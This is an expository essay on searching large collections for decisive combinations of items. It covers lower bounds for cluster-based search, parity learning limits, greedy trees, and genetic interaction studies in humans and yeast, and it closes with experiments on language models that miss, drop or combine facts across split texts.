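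3. Let C(b, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from b. One cluster covers at most C(b, k) of the C(n, k) possible sets, so t clusters cover at most t × C(b, k). If every set is equally likely to be the decisive one, the chance of success within t readings is at most t/N, where N = C(n, k)/C(b, k).

In the running example, each cluster covers 4,950 pairs and N is 10,100. Each reading can raise the chance of success by at most 1/10,100, so the average number of readings is at least (N + 1)/2, or about 5,050. For triples, N is about 1.03 million and the average is at least about 515,000.

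Random reshuffling takes N readings on average, almost exactly twice the minimum, because later rounds repeat many pairs. Avoiding repeats could save even more for a searcher who wants to be nearly certain. A list with no repeated pairs would reach a 95% chance of success in about 9,600 readings, compared with 30,100 for random reshuffling. A later section describes lists that come close to this.

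The survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) describes the extreme version of this problem, called Needle. A function is 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else, and the searcher checks one point at a time. Each miss rules out only the point just checked, so adapting to earlier results gives no advantage. The best strategy is to check the points in random order without repeats, which takes (s + 1)/2 checks on average for s points. A search for a parity-like pair is the same problem, except that each reading checks 4,950 pairs.

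The survey also explains Yao's minimax principle, which removes the assumption that every set is equally likely. A randomised strategy is a mixture of fixed ones, so if every fixed strategy takes at least 5,050 readings when averaged over all possible pairs, every randomised strategy does too. Any strategy must therefore take at least that many readings on average to find at least one of the pairs. Someone hiding a pair can guarantee this average, without knowing the strategy, by choosing the two items at random.

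### Learning parities from averages

Machine learning has a closely related limit in the *statistical query* model. A learner in this model can obtain only the average of some quantity over all the examples, with an error of up to a tolerance τ, and cannot access individual examples. Gradient descent works much like this when its gradients are imprecise.

Suppose each example has d inputs and its answer is the parity of k of them. The learner has to find which k. Different parities are uncorrelated, so a single average can be noticeably correlated with only a few of them. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), one query, which returns such an average to within an error of τ, can detect at most about 1/τ² parities. A learner that makes T queries therefore needs T/τ² to be at least on the order of d^k, which is little better than trying every group of k inputs.

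The reasoning is the same as for clusters. With 10,000 inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, one query can test about 10,000 pairs, roughly twice as many as a cluster of 100 contains. Both problems have 50 million pairs. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that a form of gradient descent using only the signs of the gradients comes close to the minimum of d^k queries.

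The limit is much lower if smaller terms reveal some of the inputs, as in a staircase. For methods of this kind, Abbe and colleagues' measure of difficulty grows as d⁴ for the product of four inputs, but only as d for a staircase that ends in the same product. In their earlier paper on staircases, they note that no statistical query method learns the products efficiently when k can grow with the number of inputs.

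*On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) points out that each independent example halves the number of possible parities, so about k log₂ d examples are enough to identify a parity of k inputs among d. For a pair among 10,000 inputs, that is about 27 examples. A learner that can see the examples can treat each as an equation and solve them together by Gaussian elimination, a standard method. This is fast if the learner has enough examples and every answer is correct.

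If some answers are wrong, elimination no longer works. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) calls the version with random errors one of the most long-standing challenges in learning theory. But *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) observes that the statistical query limit is the same with or without errors, so it applies even to the error-free problem, which is easy for a learner with direct access to the examples. The difficulty comes from working only with averages. A cluster search is difficult for a similar reason, because it works only with reports on 100 items at a time.

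### Greedy trees and correlation screening

Statisticians who choose variables one at a time run into the same problem as a searcher who promotes items. A *decision tree* predicts an outcome by testing one variable at a time. CART, a common method for building one, picks the variable most closely correlated with the outcome for each test. If the outcome is the exclusive-or of two variables, neither is correlated with it, so CART cannot distinguish them from the irrelevant ones. Once the tree has tested one of the two, the other becomes informative, but CART has no basis for picking either one first.

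Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, call this the marginal signal bottleneck and prove how severe it is. With 10,000 yes-or-no variables and a million examples, their formula gives at most a 0.44% chance that the questions behind any given prediction include either relevant variable. The tree therefore does hardly better than always guessing the average. To avoid this, the number of examples would have to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, have the same weakness.

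Comparing every possible tree would require far fewer examples, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of d, the number of variables. But there are far too many trees to compare in practice. Looking a few questions ahead is a compromise, but according to *Uncovering Feature Interdependencies in High-Noise Environments with Stepwise Lookahead Decision Forests* (2020), the lookahead must be at least k levels deep to handle an exclusive-or of k variables. That means comparing combinations of k variables, so the work again grows roughly as d^k.

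Simulations show the same failure on a smaller scale. In *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025), the outcome was always the exclusive-or of the same two variables, but random forests became significantly less accurate as the researchers added irrelevant variables. A method that searched over the structure of whole trees stayed perfectly accurate. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) reports that ordinary forests also did poorly on other outcomes that depended on variables only in combination. Two versions adapted for such outcomes did considerably better. One of them, Random Split Random Forests, makes some of its splits at random, much as a searcher might stop using flags and reshuffle.

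The bottleneck remains when the signal is faint. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian also studied outcomes in which a hidden variable has a small effect of size c on its own. Greedy trees then need at least on the order of 1/c² examples, up to the exponential limit, so an effect one tenth as strong takes about a hundred times as many. When the marginal signal is small, the amount of repeated screening needed to find suspicious evidence grows at the same quadratic rate.

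Another common shortcut is even more like promotion. With thousands of variables and few examples, a statistician may rank the variables by their correlation with the outcome, keep the top ones and discard the rest. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, proved that this keeps all the important variables under certain conditions, and showed how it fails when those conditions do not hold. In one simulation, the outcome depended on four variables and some noise. The fourth variable had a strong effect, but its correlations with the other three left it uncorrelated with the outcome.

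With 1,000 variables, screening did not keep all four in any of 200 simulated data sets, whether there were 20, 50 or 70 examples. With 100 variables and 50 examples, it kept about half the variables and included all four 49% of the time. Fan and Lv say screening could succeed only by chance. The fourth variable was in the same position as a member of a decisive set when the hit rate equals the false-flag rate.

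An iterative version kept all four variables every time. It first selects some of the visible variables, subtracts their estimated effect from the outcome, and then screens the remaining variables against what is left. Once the effects of the first three are subtracted, the fourth is clearly correlated with the remainder. This is the statistical equivalent of carrying leads forward, and it works because three of the four members are visible at the start. In the exclusive-or of two variables, neither is visible at the start, so the first screening can select them only by chance. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) gives the same weakness, that variables which matter jointly can look irrelevant alone, as a reason to use more comprehensive rankings.

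### What the limit assumes

The minimum of 5,050 readings applies to readers who report only on the cluster in front of them. A program that compared every noise curve in a library with every other would have found Schön's copies without any reader having to see both curves. The model does not cover such a program, because the program compares items across the whole collection.

The limit also assumes that the searcher doesn't know which items are likely to belong together. Suppose the 10,000 records come from ten departments of equal size, and the searcher knows that both members of the pair come from the same department. Only a tenth of the possible pairs remain, and the minimum average falls to about 505 readings. Even without that knowledge, a larger capacity lowers the minimum, to about 50 readings for clusters of 1,000.

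Finally, promotion fails only if every incomplete part of the set also looks ordinary. If readers can recognise two members of a triple as a pair, carrying that pair forward lowers the average to about 10,200 readings, compared with a minimum of 515,000 for a triple that readers can't recognise until it is complete.

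## How often decisive combinations leave a trace on their members

Promotion relies on the members of important combinations being noticeable on their own. A parity leaves no trace on its members, but we can't infer from this how often real combinations behave like parities. The closest evidence comes from genetics, where researchers look for pairs of genes that matter together and have sometimes tested every possible pair. In crosses between yeast strains, nearly all the interacting pairs they found had at least one member with a detectable effect of its own, but in a sizeable minority the members did not both have one. Results from experiments that delete genes outright are less encouraging for promotion.

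### Two-stage genome searches

A *variant* is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs. Geneticists look for variants that affect a disease by comparing thousands of people who have it (cases) with thousands who don't (controls). They usually test each variant separately. Two variants *interact* if their joint effect differs from what their separate effects would predict, and testing each one separately may miss them.

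A computer can compare any two variants, so there is no equivalent of the 100-item limit on a cluster. The difficulty is that 300,000 variants form about 45 billion pairs, and some unrelated pairs will look impressive by chance. The usual safeguard, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5%, a single variant needs a result that chance would produce less than once in six million tests. For a pair, the threshold is once in 900 billion, which a real but weak interaction may not meet.

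A two-stage search applies promotion to variants. It first tests every variant alone against a lenient threshold, then tests pairs only among those that pass. If a tenth of the 300,000 variants pass, they form 450 million pairs, a hundredth of the number formed by the full set. The search is faster, and the threshold for each pair may also be less strict, provided it is legitimate to correct only for the pairs actually tested.

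### Why simulations disagree

Marchini, Donnelly and Cardon (2005), in *Genome-wide strategies for detecting multiple loci that influence complex diseases*, compared three strategies on simulated studies with 300,000 variants: testing variants one at a time, testing every pair, and a two-stage search that promoted variants at a 10% threshold. Two of the variants affected the disease, in one of three ways:

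- Each variant multiplied the odds of disease, whether or not the other was present.
- The odds rose only in people who had both variants, and rose further with each extra copy.
- The odds rose only in people who had both variants, and extra copies made no difference.

The last two models are conjunctions, like the press that runs only while an operator holds down two buttons. In many settings under all three models, testing every pair had more *power*, meaning a better chance of detecting the real effect, than testing variants one at a time. It did so despite having to correct for up to 100,000 times as many tests. The main exception was the first model, where separate tests were often better at finding at least one of the two variants.

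The two-stage search did not do much better than testing every pair, but Marchini and colleagues had corrected it conservatively and still considered it a useful compromise. They also tried sets of three interacting variants, and found that a search for pairs was more likely to detect them than a search for single variants. An incomplete combination can therefore leave a clearer trace than any of its members, and a searcher who carries partial leads forward relies on this.

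Kooperberg and LeBlanc (2008), in *Increasing the Power of Identifying Gene-Gene Interactions in Genome-wide Association Studies*, argued for testing in two stages. They suggested that Marchini and colleagues, and another group in 2006, had seen no gain in power possibly because both corrected for every pair they could have tested. For a continuous trait such as height, they proved that the estimate of an interaction is uncorrelated with the estimates of the two separate effects. Passing the first stage therefore doesn't make a coincidence more likely to pass the second, and the searcher need only correct for the pairs actually tested. The proof doesn't cover case-control studies, but in their simulations of such studies the false alarm rate stayed at the intended level.

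Their simulations used 10,000 variants. With a first-stage threshold of 0.5%, about 50 irrelevant variants pass, which leaves some 1,200 pairs to test instead of 50 million. Two-stage searches gained as much as 40% in power over testing every pair. They gained power even when neither variant had an effect without the other, because each variant in such a pair still has an effect on average.

The gain disappeared in one situation, where each variant alone lowered the risk but the two together raised it again. At one strength of interaction, the pattern is an exclusive-or, in which people with both variants have the same risk as people with neither, and people with exactly one have a lower risk. As the simulated interaction approached this strength, the first stage increasingly discarded the variants, and testing every pair sometimes had more power.

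How well two-stage searches perform in simulations therefore depends on how the variants combine and how common they are. Suppose a variant doubles the risk of a disease, but only in people who also have a partner variant. If 10% of people have the partner, the first variant raises the risk by 10% on average. If 40% have it, the average increase is 40%. The trace a variant leaves can thus depend heavily on how common its partner is. To show how this can affect a real search, Marchini and colleagues simulated two populations that differed in how common the variants were. When the partner was common, more than 30% of simulations generally failed to detect the same variant in both populations.

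Even when two variants combine as an exclusive-or, the first leaves a trace unless exactly half of people have the second. If 10% of people have the second, the first has one effect in 90% of people and the opposite effect in the other 10%, so averaging leaves four fifths of the effect. This is one reason to expect perfectly hidden pairs to be rare in nature, at least where a searcher can average over many cases.

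### Searches for pairs in human disease

Simulations can't show how common each kind of pair is in real data. Murk and DeWan (2016), in *Exhaustive Genome-Wide Search for SNP-SNP Interactions Across 10 Human Diseases*, searched for interacting pairs in the records of 45,171 people. For each of ten diseases, they tested about 45 billion pairs in most of the data and held back 1,000 cases and 3,000 controls to check the results. Only one pair, for fungal skin infections, passed the full correction. In the held-back data, its effect was not significant and went in the opposite direction. No interaction was significant in both parts of the data for any disease.

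Murk and DeWan also followed up pairs that had come close. In their main analysis, a pair replicated if its result in the second part of the data was significant at the 5% level and in the same direction. Chance alone would produce this 2.5% of the time. For cardiac disease, 20.0% of pairs replicated when both variants had some effect alone, compared with 2.5%, the chance rate, when neither did. High blood pressure showed a similar difference, and abnormal blood fats showed weaker evidence of one, but the other seven diseases did not show one.

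This suggests that a pair is more credible when its members have effects of their own, although a two-stage search would not have changed the study's result. For cardiac disease, 16,284 variants had some effect alone. Even if Murk and DeWan had tested only pairs among those, the best replicated pair would have missed the threshold by a factor of nearly 300. Most of their searches had a good chance of detecting an interaction that raised the odds by half, but none could reliably detect one that raised them by a quarter. Murk and DeWan also left out variants with a frequency below 15%. Weak interactions may therefore be common, whether or not their members have effects of their own.

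In an earlier search, described in *GWIS*, Goudey, Rawlinson and colleagues (2013) tested every pair among about 450,000 variants for seven diseases, with roughly 5,000 people in each study. Using their own method, they reported between 57 and 312 pairs per disease, which they offered as hypotheses for follow-up. The members of these pairs often had a negligible effect alone. Murk and DeWan studied two of the same diseases, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, in about nine times as many people and confirmed no pair for either. The two studies used different tests and variants, so this does not refute Goudey and colleagues' pairs, but it is a reason not to count them as established.

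Goudey and colleagues also showed how one very suspicious item can mislead a search for combinations. With a standard test, 99% of the 500,000 highest-ranked pairs for rheumatoid arthritis included one of two variants. Each variant had a strong effect alone, so any pair that contained it looked strong, whatever the other member was. A reader who sees a very suspicious item in every cluster could make the same mistake, so the searcher should check whether a combination is more suspicious than its most suspicious member.

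### Pairs in yeast crosses

Yeast gives much clearer results, because researchers can breed thousands of offspring from the same two parents and grow them all in the same conditions. In *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* (2015), Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues crossed a laboratory strain with one from a vineyard and measured how well 4,390 of the offspring grew in 20 tests. They then checked every pair of locations in the genome for interactions, without requiring either location to have an effect alone, and found 205 interacting pairs.

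| Members with a significant effect alone | Pairs | Share | Method that could find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 153 | 75% | Promotion, or copying leads |
| One | 36 | 18% | Copying leads |
| Neither | 16 | 8% | Neither method |

Bloom and colleagues accepted a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 20 of the 205 pairs are probably coincidences, possibly including some of the 16. Each offspring had an equal chance of inheriting either parent's version of a variant, so an exclusive-or between two variants would have been hard to detect from either one alone. If such pairs were common, the full search should have found more of them.

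A second search tested only pairs in which at least one member had a significant effect alone. It made far fewer tests, so it could use a less strict threshold. It found 266 pairs, including 94 that were not among the 205, but missed 33 of the 205.

These counts cover only interactions strong enough to identify individually. Bloom and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in growth came from all pairwise interactions together, including the weaker ones. The typical figure was 9.2%. Pairs with at least one noticeable member accounted for essentially all of this, but pairs with two accounted for only about half (4.5% of the variation in growth). Weaker interactions apparently have two noticeable members less often than strong ones.

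That difference strongly affects the choice between promotion and copying. Suppose the 10,000 items contain a decisive pair of a kind drawn from the table, and readers flag noticeable members 90% of the time and ordinary items 5% of the time. Promotion would find the pair about 61% of the time, taking about 125 readings when it succeeds. Copying leads would find it about 90% of the time but could take 2,100 readings. If only half of all pairs had two noticeable members and the rest had one, promotion would succeed 43% of the time and copying about 95%. These figures are optimistic for both methods, because an effect that is statistically significant across thousands of yeast colonies may be far too small for a reader to notice.

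The number of pairs lost also depends on the threshold the searcher sets. *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* (Albert, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) studied the activity of 5,720 genes in 1,012 offspring of the same two strains. A search among locations with significant effects of their own missed 111 (29%) of the 387 interacting pairs. Yet only three of the 387 left no trace on either member. Most of the missing pairs were lost because of the significance threshold, and a more lenient one could have kept a lead to many of them.

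Genetic interactions are fairly common in yeast, but most have small effects. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* examines the strongest interaction between each pair of chromosomes in crosses of several strains, grown in ten conditions. Of these 1,200 interactions, 687 were significant, but they typically explained only 1.5% of the variation. A decisive set of evidence is supposed to settle a question outright, so it may not behave like these typically small interactions.

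### Deleting genes in pairs and triples

The crosses probably overstate how noticeable a member is when its partner is absent. Half the offspring that carry one variant also carry its partner, so the variant's average effect includes their combined effect. In the reading model, a cluster that contains one member of a pair contains the other only about 1% of the time. Experiments that delete one gene from an otherwise healthy cell, and then delete two at once, are closer to the reading model.

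Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, altered most of the roughly 6,000 genes in yeast two at a time. They deleted genes, or used weakened versions of those the cell can't live without. They built more than 23 million strains this way and compared each one's growth with the growth expected from its two single changes. About 550,000 strains grew worse than expected and about 350,000 grew better.

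The more that changing a gene on its own slowed growth, the more interactions with other genes it tended to have. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as the rest. A searcher who carried forward the genes whose individual changes did the most harm would therefore find interacting genes much faster than one who chose at random.

A search that carries suspicious items forward would still miss many serious combinations. About 1,000 yeast genes are essential, and deleting any of another 1,000 or so slows growth. Most of the remaining genes seem dispensable under laboratory conditions. Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) note in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* that about 10,000 pairs of genes are nonessential individually, but deleting both kills the cell. This can happen when two genes back each other up, so that losing either one does little harm.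 Some of these genes may slow growth when deleted alone, which would count as a trace, so fewer than 10,000 pairs may be hidden.

Kuzmin and colleagues note that only about 20% of genes appear to be necessary when a biologist deletes them one at a time. The smallest workable set is more than 70% of all genes after accounting for pairs whose joint deletion kills or harms the cell. A biologist who tested each gene alone would therefore greatly overestimate how many the cell can do without.

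The same researchers then looked for interactions among three genes. Their main survey combined changes to 151 pairs of genes with changes to about a fifth of the genome. Including some additional pairs, they tested 195,666 triple mutants. Of these, 3,196 grew worse than their single and paired changes could explain. About two thirds of the 3,196 included a pair that already interacted, so a searcher could have found them by starting from that pair. The other third showed no interaction until all three changes were present.

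The true proportion could be higher or lower than a third. Kuzmin and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs that already interacted, so triples with a visible pair are more common in their sample than among triples in general. But they also estimated that their method misses about 40% of real interactions, so some triples without a visible pair may have contained an interacting pair that the test missed. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* also questions the formula used to score triples, which predicts growth by multiplying the effects of single changes but handles interactions between pairs by subtraction. A different formula could change which triples count.

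Hidden triples could matter even if each is unlikely. Kuzmin and colleagues found that a triple was about a third as likely as a pair to interact, and that its effect was typically a quarter weaker. But there are about 2,000 times as many possible triples as pairs, and the researchers estimate that the genome contains at least 100 times as many harmful triples as harmful pairs.

### Designed experiments and software faults

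Engineers deliberately test combinations in *factorial experiments*, where they vary several factors, such as temperature and pressure, and measure the result for different combinations of settings. They have long relied on a rule of thumb called *effect heredity*, which is that two factors are more likely to interact if they also have effects alone. In *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006) analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to quantify this and two related regularities: *effect sparsity*, which means that only a few factors matter much, and *hierarchy*, which means that the effects of single factors tend to be larger than interactions.

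Heredity is a reason to test pairs of noticeable factors first, but those pairs may not include most of the interactions. Suppose 20 out of 100 factors have an effect alone, and two factors interact 30% of the time if both have such an effect, 5% of the time if only one does, and 0.5% of the time if neither does.

| Members with an effect alone | Possible pairs | Chance of interacting | Interacting pairs |
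|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 190 | 30% | 57 |
| One | 1,600 | 5% | 80 |
| Neither | 3,160 | 0.5% | 16 |

A pair of noticeable factors is 60 times as likely to interact as a pair of ordinary ones. But a search confined to noticeable factors would miss 63% of the interactions, because there are so many more pairs that include an ordinary factor. Murk and DeWan's replication rates compare how credible different kinds of pairs are, but not how many pairs of each kind there are, so they can't be used to estimate how many interactions such a search would miss.

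Software faults give some idea of how large decisive sets tend to be. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, counted how many input settings had to coincide to trigger recorded failures in several kinds of software. Most failures needed only one or two settings, and very few needed more than four. This is encouraging because the work of random reshuffling grows quickly with the size of the set. But the counts do not show whether a tester would have noticed anything odd about one of the settings alone, since a program that crashes only when two settings coincide can run perfectly with either one.

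### Combinations that nobody looked for

A search that starts from single effects cannot find a pair in which neither member has an effect on its own. If researchers using such a search report that all the pairs they found had members with noticeable effects of their own, that result is partly due to the search method.

*Yeast Growth Plasticity Is Regulated by Environment-Specific Multi-QTL Interactions* shows how such a restriction arises. The researchers had too few yeast strains to test every pair of locations with enough power, and they cited earlier work in which interactions were rare when neither location had an effect alone. They therefore searched only a subset of locations, though they lowered the usual cutoff to include more. This was sensible with a small sample, but the results aren't further evidence that hidden pairs are rare.

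The order of analysis can have a similar effect. As *Epistasis and cryptic QTL identified using modified bulk segregant analysis* points out, researchers often estimate single effects first and look for interactions only in the variation left unexplained, if they look at all. This credits part of a combination's effect to its members and makes interactions seem less important than they are.

Simulations can have the same bias. Marchini and colleagues chose single-variant effects of a size that earlier studies had reported in people. Most searches of that period tested variants one at a time, so they could report only variants that were detectable on their own. The simulations compare strategies fairly for pairs with such variants, but they don't measure how many pairs lack them.

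Testing every pair removes the restriction but leaves some bias, because correcting for so many tests makes weak interactions harder to detect. Bloom and colleagues' full search missed 94 pairs that their narrower search found. It would also have missed pairs of similar strength in which neither member was noticeable, and the narrower search could not have recovered those. Their estimate of the total variation is more reassuring, since it includes interactions too weak to identify and still suggests that pairs without a noticeable member contribute little.

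Past investigations are at least as biased as genetic studies. Investigators usually solve a case because something caught their attention, and the cases in which nothing did are missing from the record. An overseer who estimated the hit rate from solved cases would probably set it too high. The overseer could get a fairer estimate by taking decisive pairs that random reshuffling brought together and checking how often readers had flagged their members in earlier rounds, when the two were apart. Even that estimate would not apply if someone had arranged the evidence so that each piece looked harmless on its own.

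## Language models as readers: what they flag, drop and combine

The genetic studies detect traces with statistics over thousands of cases. In a search through evidence, a trace helps only if a reader, increasingly a language model, notices it and passes it on. In recent experiments on individual steps of such a search, language models combined a handful of facts well once they had them all, but they often failed to pass on a fact that looked minor, and they found fewer pairs as the text got longer.

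### What a split loses

Dividing the evidence can lose a combination before any reader makes a mistake. Xu and colleagues study systems in which each reader gets one chunk of a text and writes notes in a fixed format, and another model merges the notes into an answer. They separate three sources of loss:

- *Task noise* is the loss that remains even if every reader writes the best notes the format allows and the best available model merges them.
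- *Aggregator noise* is the further loss when the system's actual merging model works from those ideal notes.
- *Model noise* is the further loss when the readers' actual notes replace the ideal ones.

Each stage keeps a fraction of the best possible score, and the system's result is the product of the three fractions. If ideal notes can support only 60% of the best score, and merging and reading each keep 90% of what is left, the system reaches about 49% (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9). Better models can raise that to at most 60%. Xu and colleagues call this limit the silo effect. In a cluster search, the limit applies only to a single round, because reshuffling changes how the evidence is divided.

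Splitting a text can still be the better choice, because models lose accuracy on long texts. Xu and colleagues show that if a single model's loss grows faster than the length of the text, while the loss per chunk stays bounded, the divided system performs better beyond some length. Their argument assumes that the task can still be done after the text is split. If the notes have no place to record the detail that connects two items, a longer text does not make splitting any better.

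Their experiments used texts of 128,000 tokens. When asked to look up the value for a given key in a long list, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 15% of the time with the whole list and every time with chunks of 16,000 tokens. Another task was to name a character whose name the researchers had removed from a script, which may depend on conversations far apart. The same model's accuracy on this task fell from 18% with the whole script to 4% with chunks of 1,000 tokens. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens did not help, probably because an overlap joins only passages that are close together.

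The script task is weak evidence for a cap because even a model with the whole script was wrong more than 80% of the time, and the models date from 2024. A newer experiment tests the same loss inside a single model.

### Finding pairs inside a cluster

The calculations so far assume that a reader who sees a complete decisive set always recognises it. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, measured how performance on tasks of this kind changes as the text grows. They classify tasks by the number of small checks a solution needs. Finding the year a company was founded takes one check per document, while finding every contradiction takes one check per pair of documents, or 4,950 checks for a cluster of 100.

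The benchmark CTC-Bench has 12 tasks in which the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of documents, and 10 in which it grows faster. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained on each task separately. As the text grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on the proportional tasks and from 0.85 to 0.51 on the others.

This matters less in a cluster search, because larger clusters reduce the total amount of reading. If the scores stood for the chance of recognising a pair, clusters 16 times as large would still cut the total reading by a factor of nearly ten (16 × 0.6). But some of the ten tasks do not involve pairs, and the model had trained on about 20,000 examples of most tasks. A model searching for an unspecified kind of combination would probably do worse.

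Singhal and colleagues also tested block-sparse attention, a design that needs less computation. The model's attention layers process each document separately, and only the question and the answer can draw on all of them. This is much like giving each document to its own reader and combining the results at the end. Scores on the proportional tasks were almost as high as with full attention, so a test made up only of lookups would not have shown the design's weakness. On the other tasks, scores were already 27% lower than with full attention at 2,000 tokens, and the gap generally widened as the text grew.

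One task came close to a parity-like set. The model had to find three passages whose counts of some type of word, such as adjectives, added up to a given total. Nearly any passage could belong to such a triple, so one or two passages give almost no clue to the answer. Scores were near zero with either design. A program could solve the task easily by counting those words in each passage and adding up the counts. The same approach works for some less artificial combinations.

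### Facts that look minor

A reader may have an important fact and not pass it on. Psychologists study this with *hidden profile* tasks, in which a group has enough information to make the right decision but no member has all of it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks for language models.

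In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency: West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where the hotels have supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, where the school lacks privacy. Each agent then has one fact of its own:

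- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the facts about the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice because people can still reach it by its driveway. But the shared facts favour the other two places, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

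Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. People had the same difficulty on three of the tasks. They were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start.

Li and colleagues then asked whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to combine them. They compared several arrangements on 18 of the tasks:

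| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Another agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Structured exchange, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 93% | 98% |

Both models almost always chose correctly when all the facts were in the discussion, so they failed mainly at sharing facts. Summaries helped GPT-4.1 much less, since a summary can include only what an agent has already mentioned. In a separate test on three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy only to 47%. A searcher who wants every item in the pool should therefore have a program copy the items rather than ask readers to list them.

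These results do not show how often important facts look minor in real evidence. Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks automatically and kept only those in which GPT-4.1 agents usually failed with partial information and usually succeeded with all of it. Of 200 candidates, 57 passed. The benchmark measures what models do when important facts are easy to overlook, which is what matters for the hit rate.

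### Getting readers to share

In the structured exchange in the table, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. After two rounds of this, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. Nobody tells the agents that they have different facts.

The rule works partly as a quota. An agent in the emergency task has only eight facts and shares between two and four of them over the two rounds. Even if it chose four at random, it would include its private fact half the time. To give each item that same chance at random, a reader with a cluster of 100 would have to pass on 50. Asking for a reason against the leading option may transfer better to large clusters, because it gives the reader something specific to look for. For example, a reader who has to argue against using the bridge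 is prompted to mention the river.

A general instruction to disagree is less reliable. Making one of four GPT-4.1 agents argue against the others raised the group's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but doing so with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered accuracy from 89% to 31%. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the groups worked on different tasks. These results are discouraging for a search in which a hundred readers pass on evidence by talking to one another.

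Newer models still have the problem. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tested 12 models on HiddenBench. When the agents simply took turns speaking, they chose correctly 26% of the time on average. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest of the 12, reached only 43%, although it was right 95% of the time when it had all the facts.

Babu and colleagues added a controller that directs the discussion without access to the private facts. After each message, every agent reports its estimated probability for each option. The controller uses these estimates, along with measures of repetition and new evidence, to choose whether to challenge the leading option, clarify a disagreement or request more facts. It sends challenges to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least.

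The best version used fixed rules and averaged 83%, compared with 70% for agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them. The gain may come from reading the evidence in stages, as in the chemistry questions described earlier, or from the discussion itself. In tests that removed one type of request at a time, accuracy fell most when the controller could not ask an agent who had said little to share its facts. A searcher could similarly return to readers who flagged nothing. The controller needs a lot of computation because it tries out every possible request before choosing one.

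HiddenBench is easier than a parity-like set. A river just below a bridge is a reason for concern even to someone who knows nothing about the dam, so a careful reader could recognise the fact as relevant. A single share of a secret gives a reader no such reason, however good the prompt is. The agents in HiddenBench also know which decision they have to make, and all 11 facts fit easily into one reader's cluster.

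HiddenBench is harder in another respect, because its shared facts favour a wrong answer, whereas an incomplete parity favours none. Agents tended to repeat the facts everyone already knew and to agree on the option those facts supported. Readers searching through evidence may similarly flag items that fit an explanation they already think likely, and a quota would then fill the pool with those items.

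### Describing every item instead of scoring it

When a searcher knows what kind of connection to look for, readers can describe every item and a program can find the matches. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) shows how much this can help on a test called OOLONG-Pairs. Each input is a list of questions from many users. A typical task is to list every pair of users who each asked at least one question about a number or a place. The questions are not labeled by type, so the model has to infer each question's type from its meaning.

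A *recursive language model* starts with a few facts about its input, such as the length, instead of reading the whole input at once. It writes code that cuts the text into pieces and sends them to other model calls. The code stores the results and can combine them without the main model reading them all. In deeper versions, those calls can also write code and make further calls.

The scores below are for systems built on GPT-5. In OOLONG, a system must give totals or comparisons based on the labels. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must list the pairs, and its F1 score falls if it misses pairs or lists wrong ones.

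| System | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with compaction | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive, code only | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

*Compaction* means summarising earlier material when the model runs out of room. The low score is weak evidence that summaries lose pairs. GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens, so it may not have needed to summarise an input of 32,000, and GPT-5 alone did equally badly with the whole text. Part of the difficulty is writing out the answer. If 100 users qualify, they form 4,950 pairs, which a program can list quickly but a model would have to write one by one.

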